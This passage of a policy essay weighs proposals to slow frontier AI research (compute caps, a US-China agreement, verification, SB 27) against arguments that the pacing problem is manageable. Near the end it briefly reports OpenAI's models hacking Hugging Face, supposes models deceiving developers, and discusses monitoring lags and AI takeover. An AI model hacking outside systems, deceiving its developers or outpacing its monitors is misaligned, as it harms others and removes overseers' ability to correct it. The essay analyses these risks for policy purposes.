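Some researchers consider these proposals far too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) criticised the July letter almost phrase by phrase, in comments quoted by Mowshowitz. The letter opened with the claim that AI could greatly improve the future but that this was not guaranteed. Soares replied that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed this way about its safety. He saw no use in better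 security and oversight once machines far more intelligent than people were improving themselves.

Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but still defended the letter, arguing that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures. He was probably right, since people could sign the letter without agreeing on how large the danger is.

Scher, Abecassis and other colleagues of Soares drafted an international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts large training runs and dangerous research. People could keep using today's safe applications. Because the members would not trust one another, much of the draft deals with verification.

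*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's long-term proposal, calls for countries to agree to slow AI development together and for companies to make all their AI research public. The group thinks such an international agreement could gain years or even decades, compared with about one year if the United States acted alone. It would have a much better chance than a domestic cap of lasting until the needed research is done.

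Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while their government tried to slow China down. He doubts Amodei's suggestion that careful choices can make the risk very small, because he thinks that would take many years and the American lead is much shorter.

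### Would China catch up?

The AI Futures Project estimates that American models are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Much of China's progress comes from using algorithms that Americans discovered and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

If the American lead is six months, these figures imply that China would advance at about half its present speed without new American work to copy. If American companies slowed to a quarter of their present speed, China would need about two years to catch up. If they slowed only to half speed, it would never catch up. China would actually move somewhat faster, because it could still copy whatever the Americans produced, but copying could only bring it close to the American level.

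Nobody knows how much Chinese companies depend on American models. In November 2026, Reuters reported that an American official considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the two people are right, China would catch up sooner than the calculation suggests.

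Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it. Chip controls could preserve that lead during a slowdown, but they don't prevent the theft of AI models. The AI Futures Project notes that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments. If these companies raced to superhuman AI, China might have it almost immediately too. Slowing research while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

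These replies suggest that a domestic slowdown of up to a year would be tolerable, but they don't support a much longer one unless China also slows down.

### What happens when the limits come off

A slowdown can leave companies with an overhang of unused ideas or chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) warns that if a government delays large training runs but lets research continue, companies will accumulate better methods. They can then make a sudden jump when the government approves the next run, and spies have more to steal in the meantime. This is why he prefers limits on research itself to limits on training.

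A cap on research slows the accumulation of ideas but leaves the chips in place. If a company returned overnight from using 15 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research to using 64 per cent, it would have 4.3 times as much for that research. If it started from 5 per cent, it would have nearly 13 times as much. Raising the cap in small steps would avoid most of the jump, provided that the government was still in control by then.

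The danger is greater under an international agreement, because such an agreement might last for years and then collapse. The AI Futures Project calls the idle chips "dry tinder". *Plan A* includes what the group calls mutually assured compute destruction, so that no country could gain by breaking the agreement and using its idle chips.

### Checking compliance

Lifland explains that a company could cheat by misreporting what its known chips are doing or by using chips the auditors don't know about. Nearly every kind of limit is vulnerable to both. A waiting period, for example, is useless if staff can run the forbidden model in an undeclared data centre, so enforcing one also requires an account of all the company's chips.

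Tighter caps on the share of computing power used for research need better checking. A company that secretly used an extra 5 per cent of its computing power for research would increase its research by a third under a 15 per cent cap, and double it under a 5 per cent cap.

The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors with employee-level access, protection for whistleblowers and harsh penalties should be enough to enforce a limit within one country, because thousands of people work at the AI companies and a large project would be hard to hide from all of them. A foreign government could hide much more, so inspectors would need tamper-resistant equipment, such as devices that monitor the traffic between chips, and a way to find data centres outside the agreement.

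Much of this equipment is not ready. IFP wants CAISI and the industry to build prototypes, including a data centre whose work outsiders can fully verify. It also wants intelligence agencies to learn to monitor foreign computing without the other country's help. The July letter asked for this work. It would be useful even to a government that never slowed AI research, because it would reveal what other countries were doing.

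### Power in the wrong hands

A government that can halt AI research can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. The AI Futures Project considers this a point in favour of computing limits, which are the same for every frontier company. Officials could take a bribe to ignore a violation, but a chip count would make that easier to prove. They could abuse safety cases more easily, because an assessor can always present a biased decision as a matter of judgement. The secret criteria behind the limited release of GPT-5.6 have already raised suspicions of bias.

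Some people also fear that a temporary limit would become permanent. An OpenAI employee who signed the letter as "viemccoy" promised to resist a "bureaucratic hell" of requirements that no company could ever meet. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people are unlikely to forget about something as useful as AI. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again.

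Her fire comparison assumes that the danger is real, which people like those at IFP want to establish first. A fixed end date would help with both fears, because officials would have to renew the limit openly and companies could plan for its end.

### Bills and talks

Americans seem ready for a slower pace. In an Associated Press and NORC poll cited by josefely, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. The June executive order lets officials examine models before release but does not limit research.

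California may go further with SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced in early December 2026. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for frontier research from 1 April 2027. For a set period after a model's last change, these developers could train, test or sell it, or use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate their research. The bill covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 calculations.

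Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. The start date is less than four months after the bill's introduction. California's DMV took 20 months just to finish its rules for driverless cars, so the legislature would have to move unusually fast, and somebody would still have to build the auditing system.

Talks between the United States and China are at an earlier stage. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI under human control. Neither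 statement commits anyone to slowing research. IFP suggests using the dialogue for the more modest goals of writing joint guidelines on the risks of very rapid progress and preparing methods for each country to check on the other.

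## The argument that the pacing problem is manageable

Proposals to cap AI research assume that people cannot safely correct a technology that changes much faster than their institutions do. Many writers doubt this. Some welcome slow institutions as a restraint on fast technology. Others argue that a technology cannot spread faster than people can absorb it, or that governments can learn to act faster. Others accept that the mismatch in speed is dangerous but think deliberately slowing the technology is a practical answer.

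### Pace layers

In *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999), the writer Stewart Brand divided civilisation into six layers that change at different speeds. Fashion is the fastest, followed by commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. The fast layers try things out and the slow ones preserve what works. In the Long Now Foundation's *Pace Layers framework*, governance, whose "job is to be slow", reins in commerce. Brand says slow layers control fast ones "by constraint and constancy" (quoted in *Traction Heroes ep 39 pace layers*, 2026).

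His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Fast layers constantly produce changes, some of them harmful.
2. Slow layers resist and correct those changes.
3. Such corrections, at many levels, keep the whole civilisation stable.
4. Therefore civilisation can usually absorb even runaway growth in one layer.

Brand was thinking of the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which technology improves itself faster and faster. He believed people should not fear that it would crash the whole system.

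Absorbing a change can take a very long time. The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of progress, gives the example of the printing press, which helped amplify a theological conflict that led to more than a century of religious wars. Europe eventually adapted, but only after many people had died. The blog also offers some support for Brand, pointing out that Stone Age tribes could do little about a drought except move, and that no collapse since the Dark Ages has matched the scale of the Bronze Age collapse.

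Some restraints are already in place when a technology arrives. A doctor who acts on a chatbot's bad diagnosis faces malpractice law that long predates chatbots, so nobody has to react to the new technology. Other restraints have to be invented, as the rules on recombinant DNA were in the 1970s. According to the delay calculation, such restraints can arrive too late to work, even if they are very strong. Premise 2 is therefore much more likely to hold for new versions of old harms than for new kinds of harm.

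The slow layers also have to survive until they can respond. The Long Now Foundation warns that climate and ecosystems are slow only "until they aren't", and that disturbing nature at its own scale could be catastrophic. A mirror bacterium from a single laboratory would do this, attacking nature, the slowest layer, directly before governance or culture had time to respond. Pace layers describe well how societies handled the changes they survived, but they give little reason to expect that societies would handle a quick or permanent harm the same way.

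### Adoption as a speed limit

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the usual worry about fast technology is backwards, because society's ability to adapt is one of the main constraints on how fast it adopts new technologies (*Assimilated Futures*, Overcoming Bias). In 2018 the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes most technology regulation, went further, claiming that technologies "cannot outpace our ability to adapt".

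The stronger form of the argument is that a technology changes society only when people adopt it, and that people adopt only what they can adapt to. If both claims are true, technology never changes society faster than society can adapt.

The second premise is false as it stands. Hanson's own post quotes the writer Venkatesh Rao, who points out that a future can arrive before people know whether they can cope with it. Rao's example is obesity. Food became abundant before anyone discovered how badly most people would handle it.

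The first premise also has a gap, because the people who adopt a technology need not be the people it harms. A hospital, for example, can be attacked with a hacking model it never adopted. One of Hanson's readers observed that generals could start using atomic bombs without first changing the norms of warfare. Another, in the comments on Overcoming Bias, noted that a minority can profit from a technology while others are harmed, and that even if society's limits stop 99 technologies out of 100, the remaining one can still do great damage.

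The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be as profound, but to take decades. Researchers invent a method, then companies build products with it, then people start using the products, and finally organisations and laws change to suit them. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan lists what limits the speed of each stage. For example, researchers herd towards the same ideas, and a product that can do a task may still not do it reliably. Factories had to reorganise before they gained much from electric motors.

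Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should worry less about how fast AI's capabilities improve, because AI does good or harm only when somebody deploys it. They recommend resilience, the ability to react well to problems nobody predicted. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

The adoption figures mostly support them. In September 2025 their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, reported that nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. O'Reilly gives that figure for free users and says the share was below 7 per cent for paying users. In an American Medical Association survey, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024.

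These numbers are old, and AI has spread a great deal since. OpenAI had over 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and reported 1.2 billion in September 2026. Its user count thus grew by about half in a year, while a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold. The results of using AI lag even further behind. According to MIT Sloan, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent.

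Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow access no longer gives people time to adjust. People who took up dial-up internet in the 1990s waited years for prices to fall, and meanwhile learned to use it at work or at friends' houses. A new AI capability can now reach hundreds of millions of people the day a company releases it, though they still have to learn to use it well.

### AI that its own developer adopts

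The adoption limit is weakest inside AI companies, where a few thousand enthusiastic experts can start using a new model immediately. In November 2026 METR published a study, commissioned by Anthropic, of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code.

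On a simple reading, AI supplied 0.8 of the extra year of progress, so AI alone made research about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's safety policy treats progress at twice the earlier rate as "dramatic acceleration" if AI doing AI research plausibly explains it. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks the company already has. She works at METR but took no part in the study.

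Salvaggio is more sceptical. METR itself described the 80 per cent figure as substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. Even so, the study is a serious problem for any claim that a technology can't advance faster than society adopts it, because this acceleration didn't depend on anyone outside Anthropic adopting anything.

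Narayanan and Kapoor reply that faster research would not remove the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the need to reorganise a hospital or change a law. But in a footnote, they say they are more likely to be wrong if companies achieve recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says their framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement.

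By September Narayanan had gone further. He expects companies to hand AI every task they can specify, leaving people the work in between, and he thinks this human bottleneck is essential for staying in control. He thinks control could break down under "full RSI", recursive self-improvement with nobody in the loop, and considers it a better target for regulation than computing power. He has even accepted a pause under narrow conditions. *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan* records Cotra asking what he would do if a trial showed that AI could talk random high-school students through making smallpox. He agreed to pausing development until the model could no longer do this, provided open models were too weak to make the pause pointless.

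So the best-known defenders of the adoption argument do not rely on it for the case that worries Amodei most. The argument is still a good reason not to panic about how quickly AI will transform hospitals and law firms.

### Faster governance

When legislation is too slow, governments can use soft law, which includes standards, codes of conduct, guidelines and similar measures that courts do not directly enforce. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant recalls some people insisting 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. The United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology when he wrote. He argues that soft law is the best available way to close the gap between technology and its regulation, because an imperfect rule now is better than a good one that may never come, and because soft law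 can be revised or dropped as people learn.

Marchant's favourite example is stem cell research, where the leading journals publish only scientists who can show that they followed agreed standards, and a career depends on publishing. Courts can also hold a company liable for ignoring an established industry standard, and insurers can refuse to cover the company.

Most voluntary rules for AI have nothing like this behind them. Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. Outsiders would therefore have trouble finding out whether companies broke the rules, though the finding does not show that they did. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) looked at behaviour more directly by scoring 16 AI companies' disclosures against the commitments they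 had made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, but the average was 53 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. Some may have done more than they disclosed, particularly on security, but promises do little to restrain companies if nobody can check them.

Marchant acknowledges that AI is a hard case. Companies readily follow a standard that makes their products work together, but they have less reason to follow one that reduces their profits, as slowing down would. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar point about the evaluators Anthropic has let in, whom Amodei compares to bank examiners. Bank examiners are effective because the government can punish a bank that ignores them.

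Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, accepts that soft law (informal rules) needs harder law behind it. In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, Thierer (2022) expects product recalls, lawsuits and charges of unfair practices to provide that backing. He also makes an exception for harms that are likely to be irreversible, catastrophic or immediate, where precautionary limits and even prohibition may be justified.

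Another of his tools is the regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets a company try a product on real customers under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Chatham House's *Can global technology governance anticipate the future?* (2021) reports that France, Norway and Britain have used sandboxes for AI or personal data, but that many governments lack the staff to run them. Sandboxes let officials learn before they write permanent rules. They also keep the number of customers small in the meantime, so part of their value comes from slowing the product down. Sunset clauses, which give a law an expiry date, can make legislatures review existing rules.

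Sometimes governments can act late without serious harm. Thierer, in an essay on the Technology Liberation Front (2018), recalls that the US Justice Department tried to break up Microsoft in the late 1990s. While the case dragged on, new web browsers began to compete with Microsoft's. He suggests that many champions of innovation will see the pacing problem as a "pacing benefit". The example is fair, but it concerns excessive market power, which competitors can undo, unlike the harm from a pandemic.

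The other post on the Technology Liberation Front gives a more general reason to wait before regulating. It compares regulation to an investment that is hard to reverse and has uncertain returns, which is often worth postponing until more information arrives. But releasing a technology can be irreversible too. The same reasoning favours delaying whichever step is harder to undo, which would be the release if regulators can repeal a rule but nobody can recall a published model.

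### Has slowing science rarely worked?

Marchant prefers faster governance partly because he thinks attempts to slow science have rarely succeeded. Thierer adds that companies facing strict rules will move to places with looser ones, which he calls "innovation arbitrage".

Efforts to slow technologies have worked better than Marchant's claim implies. Biologists kept to the 1974 moratorium, and the FDA has slowed every new American medicine for more than sixty years. The staged release of GPT-2 fits his claim, since two recent graduates published their own copy before OpenAI had finished releasing the model. The biologists depended on one main funder and drug companies want access to one very large market, but nobody needed OpenAI's permission to copy GPT-2. Whether slowing works seems to depend less on the science than on whether people who refuse to slow down can still get the funding, customers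 or access they need.

### Slower as a way of getting further

Edward Woodhouse, a political scientist who studies technology policy, thinks people manage complicated technologies mainly by trial and error. People learn from trials only if problems have time to appear and somebody has time to examine them. Lung cancer, for example, took some 20 years to develop in asbestos workers. Running many trials at once also leaves less attention for each. Woodhouse's example is the US Environmental Protection Agency, which received several thousand proposals for new chemicals a year and could give each only weeks or months of scrutiny instead of several person-years. He concludes that a slower pace would make innovation more intelligent.

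He also thinks governments can slow it. American taxpayers support research through grants and tax deductions, and Congress could limit the deductions to technologies certified as high priorities. Companies could still develop anything else at their own risk. Woodhouse guesses that this might halve the number of new technologies, and admits that the idea is outlandish by present standards. The certifying body would also have to judge inventions before anyone knew what they were good for, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. But he is right that a government that subsidizes rapid development can choose to subsidize less of it.

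In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) tries to persuade people who want more AI to support slowing it down. His slogan, adapted from a military saying, is "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This could be true if a serious accident delays a company more than caution would have. For example, Cruise never recovered from its 2023 collision, while Waymo kept expanding. But these are only two companies, and Waymo may have had better cars.

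Slowing may also serve the companies' own interests. Thompson (2026) accepts in *Frontier Overhangs* that calls for pacing may be sincere, but points out that the leading AI companies could use the time to work through the overhangs that rapid progress has created. Investors do not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading after Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the delayed pretraining run. However, such a short wait costs little, so the rise does not show how investors would react to an expensive one.

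Leicht distinguishes pacing from a pause, which stops progress and resumes it later, possibly in a worse position. Pacing means choosing a speed and changing it as security improves or deteriorates. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) treats the ability to restrain development as one of three requirements for safe AI, along with progress on safety and accurate estimates of risk. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, shows with this division why slowing isn't enough on its own, since a developer that can slow down but can't measure the risk doesn't know when to do so.

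All this is stronger support for the claim that slowing can help than for the claim that it is feasible, because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival.

### When trial and error stops working

Brand, Hanson, Marchant and Woodhouse all rely on feedback, in which people see what a technology does and respond. Feedback works only if people can see an error, survive it and correct it in time. The most serious objection to all four is that a technology that speeds up its own development may meet none of these conditions.

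Errors inside an AI company are hard to see from outside. The public learned that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face only because the companies disclosed it, and even METR could not publish its best evidence about Anthropic. They may also be hard to see from inside, if a model deceives its developers or passes an unnoticed flaw to its successor.

People who fear an AI takeover care most about the condition that society survives the error. Drug regulators could learn from thalidomide because there were still regulators and patients afterwards. If an error gives control of the world's computers to a system that will not give it back, people will not be able to try again. How likely this is remains deeply disputed, but resilience does not address the risk because it depends on being able to recover afterwards.

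The third condition, correcting errors in time, depends on how research responds to its own results. Suppose that AI does all the research, that S is the total research effort so far, and that each doubling of S doubles the speed of research b times. In suitable units,

S′ = S^b

so the growth rate, S′/S, is S^(b − 1). If b is below 1, good ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and growth slows down. If b is above 1, growth keeps speeding up. With b at 1.2, the doubling time halves by the time S has grown 32-fold. With b at 0.8, it doubles instead.

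The longest delay that overseers can tolerate is a fixed multiple of the doubling time. If b stays above 1, that limit keeps shrinking, so any fixed response lag eventually becomes too long, even if it is short enough at first. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from past data that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, meaning b could exceed 1. Narayanan would expect research to run into limits that better software cannot remove, such as the time an experiment takes, which would lower b. A twofold speed-up at one company does not show whether b exceeds 1, because it could occur in either case.

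*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a version of the fear in which AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade. At that rate, an 18-month response lag would cover 15 years of change at today's pace, and the seven years that an American workplace safety standard takes on average would cover 70. A society that could adapt to each of those changes given enough time might still fail to adapt to all of them at once.

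Sandberg adds that a general speed-up widens the gap between fast and slow agents, whether people, companies or machines. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff had up to an hour to detect suspicious activity and rule out a false alarm. A model that took one action a second could take 3,600 actions in that hour. Overseers can narrow the gap by using AI themselves, but then they have to trust that AI.

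This objection does not apply to most technologies, and it may not apply to AI for long if b turns out to be low. But past success at adapting is poor evidence about a technology that shortens its own doubling time, because none of the earlier technologies shortened theirs much.

### Rules that outlive their reason

People who distrust pacing fear the opposite, that a rule adopted in an emergency will never go away. Thierer cites a 2017 study by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68 per cent of US federal regulations had never been updated and another 17 per cent only once. Some of those rules may be unchanged because they still work, so the figures are weaker evidence of neglect than he suggests. Still, they make it unwise to assume that somebody will remember to loosen a temporary limit.

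Critics' usual example is nuclear power. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that increasingly strict American safety rules had quadrupled the cost of a nuclear plant, even after adjusting for inflation. Builders had to redo finished work when the rules changed, and paid interest on their loans during the resulting delays. If he was right, the rules did great harm, because utilities went on burning coal, which has killed hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity as nuclear power has.

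The evidence is mixed. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the end of the century, and most of those orders came before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 led to much stricter rules. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and borrowing had become expensive. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the increase in construction costs from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. They also found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of that increase. However, regulation may have led to some of the extra supervision.

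The Vogtle plant in Georgia shows how hard it is to apportion the blame. Its owners applied for a licence for two new reactors in March 2008, and the first entered commercial service in July 2023. They received the licence in February 2012, so the review took about four of those fifteen years. The builders also started with an unfinished design and inexperienced suppliers, and the company that designed the reactor went bankrupt during construction.

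In Woodhouse's view, nuclear power suffered from too little pacing at the start as well as too much later. Manufacturers sold 1,000-megawatt reactors without waiting for experience with smaller ones, and before anyone had decided what to do with the waste. If they had scaled up in steps, they would probably have found more of the faults while each correction was still much cheaper, before dozens of large plants were under construction.

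The rules have also loosened at times. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has extended the original 40-year licences of most American reactors by 20 years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and to reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation does some harm. That assumption had shaped the rules for half a century. Scientists still disagree about it, partly because any effect of a very small dose is too small to measure.
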